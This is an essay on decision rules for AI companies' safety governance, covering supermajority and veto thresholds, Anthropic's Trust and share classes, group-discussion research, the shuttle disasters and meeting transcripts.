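Research on mock juries shows that requiring unanimity also makes people deliberate longer. For *Inside the Jury* (1983), Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington showed a filmed murder trial to 69 mock juries of 12, drawn from real jury pools in Massachusetts. Juries that needed all 12 votes for a verdict deliberated for 138 minutes on average, compared with 103 minutes for those that needed ten and 75 for those that needed eight. The juries that needed unanimity also examined the evidence and the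 judge's instructions more thoroughly. Under the lower thresholds, juries tended to vote early and stop soon after they had enough votes, and people in the minority spoke less.

Real juries provide some support. Shari Diamond, Mary Rose and Beth Murphy (2006) studied recordings of 50 civil juries in Arizona, where six of eight jurors can decide a verdict. In some cases, jurors said openly that they did not need to persuade a holdout. Moving on without the holdout saves time if that juror is being stubborn, but it could lead to a wrong verdict if no one else has understood the evidence.

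However, some of the extra time under unanimity is spent wearing down dissenters, and a company can put more pressure on them than a jury can. A company can also get much of the benefit of unanimity by letting four votes out of five decide, but only after the fifth person has explained their objection and the others have answered it.

### A supermajority protects whatever happens without a vote

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, simple majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single change of mind break a tie. A supermajority rule treats the options unequally by favouring the default, so it is cautious only if the default is safe.

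The same five reviewers can illustrate this with a training run that is already under way.

| Rule for the run | Unsafe runs that continue | Safe runs that stop |
|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer can halt it | 0.24% | 83.2% |
| Continuing needs four votes | 3.1% | 47.2% |
| A simple majority decides | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| Halting needs four votes | 47.2% | 3.1% |
| Halting needs all five votes | 83.2% | 0.24% |

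A board that requires four votes of five for every major safety decision would therefore be strict about releases but reckless about halts, because two members could block either. The chair could also influence the result by asking the board to "approve a pause" rather than "approve continuing", so a company should decide in advance which side needs the votes.

The effect of absences depends on whether the rule counts the whole board or only those present. If a release needs four votes from a board of five and one director is ill, the other four must all agree. If it needs four fifths of those present, three directors can approve it if only they attend. The first rule favors the default when directors are missing. That is sensible for publishing weights, where the default is not to publish. It could be disastrous for an emergency halt, because the run would continue if the people needed to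 stop it were asleep.

Repeated votes can also weaken a threshold. Suppose executives bring an unsafe model back every month, and the reviewers judge it afresh each time with the same accuracy. The chance that four of five approve it at least once rises from 3.1 per cent with a single vote to about 31 per cent over a year. Real reviewers would remember their earlier votes, so the true figure is probably lower, but they may also grow tired of refusing, which would raise it. A company could require new evidence or a change to the model before a second vote.

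A threshold is also only as strong as the rule for changing it. If publishing weights needs four votes of five, but three directors can amend that requirement, then those three can lower the threshold first and then approve publication. Lowering the threshold should therefore need at least as many votes as the decision itself. A simple majority could reasonably make the rule stricter, provided that a later majority cannot undo the change just as easily.

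### One person to stop, several to restart

People with the power to halt a training run normally use it only when they see something alarming. The table instead assumes that each person votes on every run and is wrong three times in ten, which is why letting any one of five people halt a run would stop 83 per cent of safe runs. Suppose instead that each of the five would notice and stop 40 per cent of dangerous runs, and would wrongly stop 2 per cent of safe ones. Together they would stop about 92 per cent of dangerous runs and about 10 per cent of safe ones. That may be acceptable if most interruptions last a day.

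If an investigation after the halt makes each of five reviewers right 90 per cent of the time, requiring four votes to restart would let through only about 0.05 per cent of unsafe runs and hold back 8 per cent of safe ones. Requiring all five votes would hold back 41 per cent of safe runs and add little protection. A one-person halt therefore works well with a four-vote restart.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks companies to write down who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work restarts and who can override it. Anyone who overrides a pause should have to record the reasons before the release. Sharma also suggests that finance staff work out what a 90-day delay would cost before the board approves a launch. This matters for voting because directors who learn during the vote that a pause would cause a financial crisis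 can no longer vote on safety alone.

The usual objection to vetoes is that people misuse them. In the parliament of Poland-Lithuania, a single deputy could end the session and cancel everything it had passed, and by the eighteenth century foreign powers were paying deputies to do so. An executive could hold up a rival team's training run to get more computing capacity for their own team. A company can limit such misuse by requiring anyone who uses a veto to name a specific danger, and by letting the veto lapse if an independent reviewer finds that the danger does not exist. But if vetoes are too easy to overturn, the people who hold them can't reliably block a dangerous decision.

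OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training runs give each of several senior leaders a veto, so a run needs the consent of all of them. If three independent reviewers were each right 70 per cent of the time, this rule would let through 2.7 per cent of unsafe runs and block 66 per cent of safe ones. In practice, the first figure is probably higher and the second lower, because the leaders read the same safety case and work under the same chief executive.

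Feddersen and Pesendorfer's reasoning could also apply to the three leaders. The head of research may decide that a private doubt is probably mistaken if the head of safety and the chief scientist are both content, while those two reason the same way about their own doubts. This is less likely because a veto sends the team back to improve its safety case without ending the project, and because the assigned critic's dissent report gives the leaders a specific objection to discuss. OpenAI could reduce the risk further by asking each leader to record a view before learning the others'.

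OpenAI's chief executive makes release decisions after hearing from the company's safety advisers. A single decision-maker who was right 70 per cent of the time would approve 30 per cent of unsafe models, nearly twice as many as five equally accurate people deciding by majority vote. Good advice should lower that share, but only if the chief executive follows it even when it is unwelcome. OpenAI could leave ordinary releases to the chief executive but require the board's consent when, say, two thirds of the advisers object.

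### Who can alter Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The outside trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose most of the company's directors, so the security of every other safeguard depends partly on how many votes it takes to change the Trust. The rules have changed several times. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) said that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the Trust without the trustees' consent, as a failsafe in case the trustees behaved badly. The required supermajority would rise over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had not disclosed the thresholds, so outsiders could not tell whether a few large investors could meet them.

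By early October 2026, Anthropic's charter gave the Trust more protection. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that turning the Trust's special share into an ordinary one required the Trust's own consent and supermajorities of several classes of shareholder. Any way of overriding the trustees therefore had to be in the separate trust agreement, which was still private.

Anthropic filed that agreement later in the month, when it applied to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out a new division of votes. The shares began trading on 19 November, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

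| Class of share | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other directors |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | The remaining 49.9% |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only |
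| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it |

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that under these terms the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. Requiring two groups to agree is in principle a stronger protection than a single high threshold, because each group can block the other. The Trust's share also has no expiry date, so the trustees keep their power unless someone changes the rules.

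The value of requiring employees' consent depends on how independent they are. They work for managers led by the founders, and many own shares that could lose value if the trustees delayed a product. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board within days. An employee vote would probably stop founders who had lost their staff's confidence, but it is a much weaker check on popular founders in a dispute with four trustees whom most employees have never met. But staff who joined Anthropic because of its safety mission might defend the Trust against founders who had abandoned that mission.

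How much a supermajority requirement protects depends on who holds the votes, so the percentage alone can be misleading when one group holds a large share. If a change needed two thirds of the general vote, founders who start with 50.1 per cent would need only a third of everyone else's votes. A threshold of 75 per cent would require half of the others' votes, and one of 85 per cent would require 70 per cent of them.

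A majority of the Anthropic founders who remain in the holding company decides how to vote its share, so at present four people control 50.1 per cent of the general vote. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' control ends only once fewer than three of them have remained for 90 days. If three remained, two of them could decide how to vote the founders' share.

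If no majority of the founders agrees, the votes of the founders' share divide in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) also describes. If 60 per cent of Class A votes favoured a proposal, 60 per cent of the founders' votes would too. A split among the founders therefore leaves the decision to shareholders who otherwise have almost no say, rather than blocking the proposal.

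The founders and employees may be able to limit the Trust without amending it. The Trust chooses four of the seven directors, a majority if all four vote together. But 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) reports that when the trustees pick someone for one of those four seats, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of the employees. In a dispute, the trustees can therefore be sure of only three seats, one short of a majority.

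Anthropic's safety policy requires both the board and the Trust to approve some Risk Reports. The two approvals are not fully independent, because the trustees chose most of the directors and both bodies read the same report, so they are likely to share some blind spots. Sharma asks how the company would resolve a disagreement between management, the board and the Trust. If the Trust refuses to approve a report about an unreleased model, the company can hold the model back. A refusal has much less effect once the model is in use, unless someone has the duty to withdraw it.

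A vacant seat can change the result of a board vote. In late October 2026, one of the Trust's four seats on the board was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trustees and three others. According to loops, the charter in force earlier that month let the chief executive break a tie. Until the trustees filled the seat, the chief executive would therefore have decided any vote that split along those lines.

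## Which rules of discussion bring out doubts and private knowledge?

Groups tend to talk about what all their members already know, so a fact that only one person knows often has little effect on the decision. Experiments suggest that groups do better if they go through the evidence before anyone states an opinion, and that a colleague who really disagrees is more useful than one who is only playing devil's advocate. But a good discussion achieves little if the person who makes the final decision never hears the objections, as happened before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

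### The hidden-profile problem

A decision is a *hidden profile* if the facts everyone knows point to the wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by combining facts that its members hold separately. Stasser and Titus (1985) illustrated this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* with eleven equally convincing facts. In a version for an AI company, three reviewers must decide whether to release a model. All three know the four facts in favour of release. They also all know one of the seven facts against it, but the other six are split among them, two each.

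| Reviewer | Facts for release | Facts against release | First impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | Release |
| Second | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 4, 5 | Release |
| Third | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 6, 7 | Release |
| All three together | Four | Seven | Hold back |

Stasser and Titus expected that discussion would often fail to correct the mistake, even though each reviewer can tell the others two new facts against release. They reasoned that a shared fact is more likely to come up because more people can mention it, and that people tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer.

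Suppose each reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all three know then has about a 66 per cent chance of coming up (1 − 0.7³), while a fact that only one knows has a 30 per cent chance. On average, the group will hear 2.6 of the four facts for release and only 2.5 of the seven against. If the reviewers are also half as likely to mention facts that count against their first impression, the 2.5 falls to 1.3.

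In the experiment, groups of four students chose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight attractive qualities, and the other two had four each. When every student read the full descriptions, 83 per cent of groups chose A. In the other groups, each student read about only two of A's good qualities but all four bad ones, and only 18 per cent chose A. The experimenters had warned the students that their descriptions might differ. When all the descriptions favoured the same weaker candidate, support for that candidate rose from 61 per cent before the discussion to 75 per cent after it.

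In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined the results of 65 such studies. Groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when every member had all the information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a later study of group decisions. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) report two more of the results in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*. The quality of a group's decision had a correlation of 0.56 with the amount of private information the group brought out, and 0.25 with the share of the discussion spent on that information (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). More capable groups may both share more and decide better, so these figures do not prove causation. But they suggest that a company should worry more about whether every private fact comes out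 than about how long people discuss it.

Nicholson and colleagues cite an estimate that almost half of groups would fail to choose the best option even if every fact came out, because people give more weight to evidence that fits their first choice. Rewards do not seem to solve the problem either. When Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid people for choosing the best option, groups found it less often than they would have by guessing. Accountability to an outside audience can make individuals think harder, but they still can't consider facts they haven't heard, and it did not help groups in another experiment.

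Groups of AI agents have the same problem, which matters if a company uses them to review safety evidence. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested 15 models on 65 hidden-profile tasks. Groups of agents chose correctly 30 per cent of the time, while a single agent with all the facts did so 81 per cent of the time. A simple protocol for structuring the discussion improved the groups' results substantially, and newer models may do better.

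### Evidence before opinions

Groups can do much better when members share evidence before saying which option they prefer. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment in which groups that exchanged evidence first solved the hidden profile 40 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for groups that revealed their preferences first. In a related experiment, people working alone did worse after learning what others supposedly preferred, even when one of those others preferred the right option.

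These results complicate the common advice for everyone to write down a judgement before a meeting. The students in Stasser and Titus's experiment did so privately, and most groups with a hidden profile still failed. Writing a judgement first protects people from their colleagues' influence, but it can also commit them to a view they then defend. A company could instead ask reviewers to list facts and doubts first, such as "the monitoring software failed twice last week", and to write their recommendations only after reading one another's lists.

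It also helps if everyone knows who holds which kind of information, according to research that Nicholson and colleagues review. A chair could introduce one reviewer as the person who ran the cyberattack tests and another as the person who checked the containment. If nobody has mentioned containment after half an hour, the others will know whom to ask. In a meta-analysis that the British Psychological Society describes, groups gained more from sharing private information when their discussions were highly structured.

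There is less evidence for having leaders speak last. In a 1977 experiment, Matie Flowers trained some group leaders to announce their preferred solution at the start, and others to hold it back and encourage everyone to speak. The groups whose leaders held back proposed more solutions and mentioned more facts. Because those leaders also encouraged discussion, the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from the timing. But if learning a stranger's preference makes people worse at weighing evidence, learning the chief executive's preference probably does too.

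Nicholson and colleagues tested another remedy based on the "premortem", in which a group imagines that its decision has failed badly and works out why. In a hiring task, the exercise improved both information sharing and decisions. It may be especially useful inside a company, because it lets an engineer describe a danger without openly opposing the launch.

### Assigned critics and real dissenters

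A company can also appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the proposal whatever they believe. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people who heard from a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, also conclude from earlier research that groups do better with an assigned critic than with expert advice alone.

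Assigned criticism has drawbacks and limits. In one experiment that Nicholson and colleagues cite, devil's advocacy improved decisions but caused more personal friction. In another, each member of a three-person group had to argue for a different candidate. These groups shared more private information but did not make better choices.

Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared assigned dissent with sincere dissent. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of their experiments, in which each participant discussed how much compensation to award in a case. The experimenters had secretly written everyone else's arguments. Two of the others agreed with the participant that the award should be low. In some sessions a third argued for a high award, either out of apparent conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Although the arguments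 were identical, the devil's advocate mainly led participants to think of more support for their original view.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. Sincere dissent worked better than three versions of the devil's advocate, including one in which the advocate was known to believe the assigned position. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending.

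Sincere dissent can help even if the dissenter is wrong. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked groups of three to choose the best of four applicants for a pilot's job. The experimenters formed the groups after learning which applicant each person preferred.

| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best applicant |
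|---|---|
| All preferred the same weaker applicant | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, but nobody preferred the best applicant | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one preferred the best applicant | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had all the information (for comparison) | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Groups whose members disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71 per cent of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54 per cent for groups that agreed. But when the members disagreed and all began with wrong answers, three quarters of the groups still failed. Stasser and Titus had found no benefit from giving members conflicting information, although Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that this had not reliably made them disagree.

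An assigned critic also lacks the private knowledge that gives a real doubter doubts. OpenAI's rules for training runs ensure that someone writes a dissent report, but not that the writer sincerely disagrees. The company could first ask whether anyone already has serious doubts, and assign the report to someone without them only if nobody comes forward. Being assigned the report can also protect a sincere critic, who can tell an annoyed manager that the job was to find fault.

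### The night before the Challenger launch

Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's booster rockets, whose joints used rubber seals called O-rings. On 27 January 1986 its engineers learned that the next morning's launch would be in severe cold, and feared that the rubber would be too stiff to seal the joints in time. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later reconstructed what followed (times are Eastern).

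1. At about 2.30 p.m., Robert Ebeling called Thiokol's engineers together in Utah. They agreed that the forecast was far below any temperature for which they had data.
2. At 5.45 p.m., Thiokol raised the problem in a teleconference with NASA. One NASA manager understood the company to be recommending a delay. Another, Stanley Reinartz, did not, and decided against telling more senior officials.
3. In a second call, from 8.45 p.m., Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Bob Lund, advised against launching below 53°F, the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. George Hardy of NASA said he was "appalled" by the advice, but added that he would not launch against it.
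4. At about 10.30 p.m., Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk in private and muted the line for about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting. A senior vice-president, Jerry Mason, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision.
5. Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching. Boisjoly testified that nobody had asked whether he agreed.

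Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after it took off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

Normally Thiokol had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. Lund testified that this time he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove that the boosters would fail, and could not. Boisjoly had no figures for how much the cold increased the danger, and hot gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight in warm weather. Because the burden of proof had been reversed, this uncertainty became a reason to launch rather than to wait.

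Some evidence supported the managers. Mason recalled tests in which O-rings still sealed after engineers had cut large pieces out of them, and both Mason and Lund remembered the final discussion as calm and rational. But neither side used the better evidence that was available. Seals had shown heat damage on all four earlier flights at 63°F or below, and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. The discussion had focused on flights with damage, which left out most of the warm flights and made the effect of temperature harder to see.

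NASA had followed its formal review procedure, with written certifications at each level. Yet the officials who made the final decision did not know that Thiokol had first advised against the launch or that its engineers still objected. The Presidential Commission concluded that these officials would very probably have stopped the launch if they had known all the facts. This was a different kind of hidden profile, in which the engineers shared what they knew but managers did not pass it on.

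### Columbia, seventeen years later

On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, and again all seven people on board died. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Engineers had wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not try to get them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff had stayed silent, and that engineers once again had to prove the situation was unsafe.

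NASA's reforms after Challenger did not last. The investigators' report, which the Center for Public Integrity quotes, found that practices from that time, including schedule pressure and "a silent safety program", "had returned". The Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find ‘echoes’ of previous shuttle disaster* reports that managers had undone the lessons over time, and that NASA had flown 87 missions since Challenger.

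Those flights may have been part of the problem. Vaughan, a sociologist who studied both accidents, describes how experts repeatedly came to treat unexpected damage as normal. Each safe return made the next warning easier to dismiss, much as happened with the Nimrod aircraft. An AI company's rules for discussion could become a formality in the same way. To detect this, the company could have an outsider choose a few past decisions each year and ask the staff involved whether they had held back any doubts.

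The Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned that the changes it recommended would be difficult to make and that people inside NASA would oppose them.

### A formal channel for dissent

Some organisations give employees a way to challenge a decision outside the meeting. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disagrees with an official position can file a "differing professional opinion" in writing. A manager appoints a small panel to examine it, and the panel usually includes someone from a list that the employee suggests. A senior official then decides the matter and explains the decision to the employee, who can appeal. The employee can also ask the agency to publish the documents. Under a separate procedure, staff who disagree with a draft document can attach their objections to it, so that whoever signs the document sees them.

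Michael Peck, a former NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the first procedure in 2013. Peck argued that Diablo Canyon should shut down until its owner showed that the plant could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. A panel disagreed, and the agency rejected Peck's appeal in September 2014. The process took more than a year, and the plant kept running throughout.

Peck received a reasoned answer from people who had not made the original decision, which is more than Anthropic promises staff who comment on a draft Risk Report. But a process that takes a year would be too slow to help before a model's weights are released. A company could require a panel to answer within seven days and postpone the release until it does. To prevent people from using objections to stall, the panel could dismiss on the first day any objection that contains no new evidence or argument.

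The number of successful objections is a poor measure of how well such a channel works. Panels may reject nearly all objections because the objections are weak or because the panels are biased, and staff may file none because they are content or afraid. The NRC forbids retaliation, but a poor appraisal or a missed promotion can have many explanations, so a ban is hard to enforce case by case. A company could compare the later pay, promotions and departures of people who filed objections with those of similar colleagues. With only a few objectors a year, it would need several years of data to detect anything but severe retaliation. Legal protection for whistleblowers may help, but usually only after someone's career has been harmed.

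### An order of proceedings for a release meeting

These findings suggest seven steps for a meeting about whether to release a model. The first and last steps are based on accident investigations, and the other five on experiments with small groups, mostly of students.

| Step | Main evidence | Laboratory evidence alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The chair asks whether the team has shown that the model is safe enough, and says that the company will otherwise hold it back | Engineers had to prove danger before both shuttle accidents | No |
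| 2. Reviewers separately write down facts and doubts, but no recommendations | Groups overlook facts that one member holds | Yes |
| 3. The group goes through every list before anyone states a preference | 40 per cent of groups succeeded, against 7 per cent | Yes |
| 4. Everyone imagines that the release has gone badly wrong and suggests why | Nicholson and colleagues' hiring task | Yes |
| 5. Someone with real doubts argues against release, or an assigned critic does if nobody has any | Schulz-Hardt and colleagues; Nemeth and colleagues; Schwenk's meta-analysis | Yes |
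| 6. Reviewers write down their recommendations, then read them out, with the most senior person last | Flowers's experiment, and experiments on learning others' preferences | Yes |
| 7. The chair sends the final decision-maker the original advice, any changes to it and the remaining objections | Senior NASA officials never heard the engineers' advice | No |

If some participants leave to talk privately and return with different advice, the chair should ask each person who gave the original advice whether they now agree, and why. At Thiokol, this would have required Boisjoly and Thompson to answer in front of NASA. Hardy had already said that he would not launch against the company's advice, so open disagreement among its staff might have stopped the launch.

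Meeting in person may also help. *Zooming in and Zoning out*, a study of classroom teams during the COVID-19 pandemic, found that teams made worse hidden-profile decisions over video than face to face. A company with staff in several cities could still collect the written lists before a call, which would matter more than usual if people find it harder to speak up over video.

The laboratory results may not carry over fully to a company, because the students had little at stake and each problem had a best answer that the experimenters knew. Some less direct evidence comes from real organisations. Klocke (2007) cites an analysis of historical cases in which top management teams that were more open to outside information made better decisions. However, researchers who study past decisions usually know how they turned out, which may lead them to see more openness in the successful teams.

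Steps 2 to 6 are still worth trying because they take so little time. The groups that disagreed in Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' experiment talked for only about eleven minutes longer than the groups that agreed. Even an extra day of meetings would be a small delay before publishing weights that nobody can recall. For a routine update that the company can withdraw within minutes, the written lists alone may be enough.

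## What should be recorded, and who should see it?

A company should keep the evidence, estimates, objections and votes behind a major decision, but it probably should not publish every word of the discussion. When members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned that the public would eventually read transcripts of their meetings, they prepared more thoroughly, but newer members spoke up less when the committee chose a policy. The loss of candour from keeping records depends partly on who will read them.

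A board that can stop a release needs the record before the release. The record has to be short enough to read in time, with the options and unanswered objections at the front. Senior NASA officials might have stopped the Challenger launch if they had received a one-page note of the engineers' objections.

Staff who consult the record months or years later to learn from past mistakes need to know what people expected and how confident they were, because people who know how something turned out tend to misremember what they predicted. These staff rarely need names, but an investigator or judge does, along with the original, dated documents and a list of everyone who received them, to establish who knew what and when.

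The different uses of a record can conflict. An engineer may be willing to write "we probably miss a third of attacks" for colleagues who will fix the monitoring, but not for a lawyer who will read it aloud in court. If a company keeps one file for every reader, its staff may record very little.

### The administrative record in American law

When someone challenges a US agency's decision, the court normally looks only at the administrative record, meaning the material that was before the agency when it decided. This lets the court check the agency's stated reasons against the evidence the agency had at the time.

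The leading case, *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), concerned a plan to build a six-lane motorway through a park in Memphis. Federal law allowed this only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative. The Secretary of Transportation approved the route without written findings, and government lawyers later defended the decision with sworn statements that officials had made for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that these statements could not replace the record of what the Secretary had before him when he decided. It sent the case back for a judge to examine that record, and to question officials if the record did not explain the decision.

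Under this rule, an agency cannot defend a weak decision with a study it commissioned afterwards, and its opponents usually cannot attack the decision with facts that emerged later. A company could review its own decisions in the same way. For example, if attackers discover a new technique in May, that does not show that a March release was careless unless the March tests had already shown signs of the danger.

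The agency compiles the record itself, so it can leave out awkward documents. In the census case, the record the government first produced did not include the papers that showed its official reason was contrived. At a company, someone outside the team that wants the release should therefore compile the record.

Agencies also usually leave out drafts and internal advice. Federal appeals courts have generally accepted this, partly because officials might otherwise advise less frankly. The Federal Reserve's experience is a rare test of that concern.

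### What happened when the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. Its staff had taped meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and had archived transcripts of the recordings. Members believed that nobody kept the tapes, and most learned of the transcripts only in October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the transcripts after a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought their words were private with what they said once they expected the public to read them.

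The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that the committee could not work well if members had to worry about their "half-thought-through" ideas being published. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested this using meetings from 1989 to 1997. At each meeting Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other members responded, and the committee voted. Members were less likely to speak against his proposal after 1993, even when Meade and Stasavage allowed for economic conditions and inflation forecasts. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, give the raw counts from the same data.

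| Voting members of the committee | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 32 | 32 |
| Opinions and votes given | 325 | 320 |
| Spoke against Greenspan's proposal | 48 (15%) | 27 (8%) |
| Voted against it | 35 (11%) | 13 (4%) |
| Spoke against it but voted for it | 27 | 16 |

The votes complicate this result. The Federal Reserve published them throughout, so releasing the transcripts should not have affected them, yet votes against Greenspan fell even more sharply than spoken disagreement. Meade and Stasavage found no effect on votes once they allowed for other influences, but the raw counts suggest that something else was also making the committee more agreeable. In *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, Gardner and Woolley (2017) point out that more moderate members had joined and that Greenspan may have worked harder to win agreement.

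*Transparency & Deliberation* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) dealt with this problem by comparing newer members with more experienced ones. A change in the economy or in Greenspan's style would affect everyone, but publication should affect newcomers most because they have more to gain or lose from how outsiders judge them. The study followed the 19 people who were on the committee when the transcripts came to light, over the four years before and the four years after. It used software to count words and identify topics, and analysed two parts of each meeting separately.

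In the first part, members describe the state of the economy, and they can prepare their remarks in advance. After 1993, newcomers cited more figures and covered a wider range of topics, relative to veterans. In the second part, members respond to the chairman's proposal, and here newcomers spoke less. Compared with a colleague who had 20 more years of experience, a newcomer reduced their statements by an extra third of the pre-1993 average and their questions by an extra half. Newcomers also became slightly less likely to use language associated with dissent, although this result was not statistically significant with a more detailed set of topics.

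To judge the overall effect, Hansen and colleagues checked whether the topics a member raised came up later in other members' remarks. Newcomers became more influential by this measure, including with Greenspan, so the gain from preparation seems to have outweighed the loss from conformity. But members may take up a topic without learning anything useful about it, and the researchers do not claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

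### Did the committee decide worse?

Two other studies suggest that publication did little harm overall. Gardner and Woolley searched every transcript from 1978 to 2007 for words and phrases people use when they reason. These appeared in 14.3 per cent of sentences before the change and 18.6 per cent after. However, the rise began when Greenspan became chairman in 1987, and publication had no significant effect once they controlled for leadership and other factors. This is weak evidence about dissent, since a member can give elaborate reasons for agreeing with the chairman.

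In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) analysed 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings. Disagreement with the chairman fell after 1993, but they estimate that members became more likely to recommend the right policy overall, doing better in recessions and worse in booms. They suggest this is because members who wanted to look competent and unbiased held back their usual preference for higher or lower rates. That would be a benefit of conformity, but the estimate depends on a statistical model of which policy was right, since nobody could observe that directly.

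Some of the debate may also have moved out of the official meetings. Greenspan had predicted that members would settle their positions in private beforehand. Swank and colleagues quote Laurence Meyer, who joined in 1996 and found "a much truer give-and-take" in a smaller meeting the day before than in the official one. Meyer's account cannot show that such meetings were new, because he was not there before 1993. But spoken dissent fell most, from 17 cases to 5, among the Washington-based governors, who could attend the smaller meetings.

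An AI company should probably expect more conformity than occurred at the Federal Reserve. A Fed governor's full term is 14 years, while an engineer's pay next year may depend on the people in the room. Delaying publication for five years would also do little to reassure an employee whose manager can read the transcript the next day.

### Four forms of record

| Form | What readers gain | Main weakness |
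|---|---|---|
| Full transcript, published promptly | They can check everything that people said in the meeting | Junior people may object less, and debate may move elsewhere |
| Minutes with named dissents | They learn who objected and why | Doubts that people dropped before the vote disappear |
| Publication after a delay | Outsiders can compare the decision with its results | It comes too late to stop anything, and five years did not remove the effect on newcomers |
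| Full record for a few readers | They can see sensitive evidence in time to act | Staff may fear those readers more than the public |

Minutes that record only votes would miss most disagreement. According to Iaryczower and colleagues, 22 per cent of the recommendations committee members voiced between 1970 and 2008 differed from the final decision, but only 7 per cent of formal votes did. A company should therefore record each serious objection, even if the person who raised it later votes in favour.

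Restricting access to the record will not necessarily make people more candid, since people tend to shift their stated views towards those of a known audience. If the only reader is a chief executive who wants the launch to go ahead, a private record could encourage more conformity than a public one. Adding a reader with no stake in the launch, such as an outside trustee, may help.

Members of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee debate freely on the first day and read prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank reached a useful compromise by committing to publish transcripts of the second day only, with an eight-year delay. Hansen and colleagues support this division because publishing only the second day can encourage careful preparation without discouraging members from voicing half-formed ideas on the first.

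A company could leave its discussion untranscribed but keep what people write before and after it. Reviewers' written lists of doubts and their final recommendations would already make up most of the record. Someone would still have to write down any objection first raised in the discussion, or it could be lost.

### Why companies may prefer to write little down

In an American lawsuit, the other side can usually demand relevant internal documents, and shareholders sometimes can too. A memo that describes a danger is also evidence that the company knew about it. Ilya Sutskever sent his memo about Sam Altman as a disappearing email, but lawyers questioned him about it under oath two years later.

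Public bodies face a similar temptation. Swank and colleagues cite research by Alasdair Roberts on governments that responded to freedom-of-information laws by changing how they kept records or by not creating them.

Destroying records can be worse than keeping them. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chat messages for an antitrust case brought by Epic Games and others. He told the jury it could infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google, and Google lost. A company that never writes anything down avoids this problem, but its directors may be unable to prove that they considered a risk carefully.

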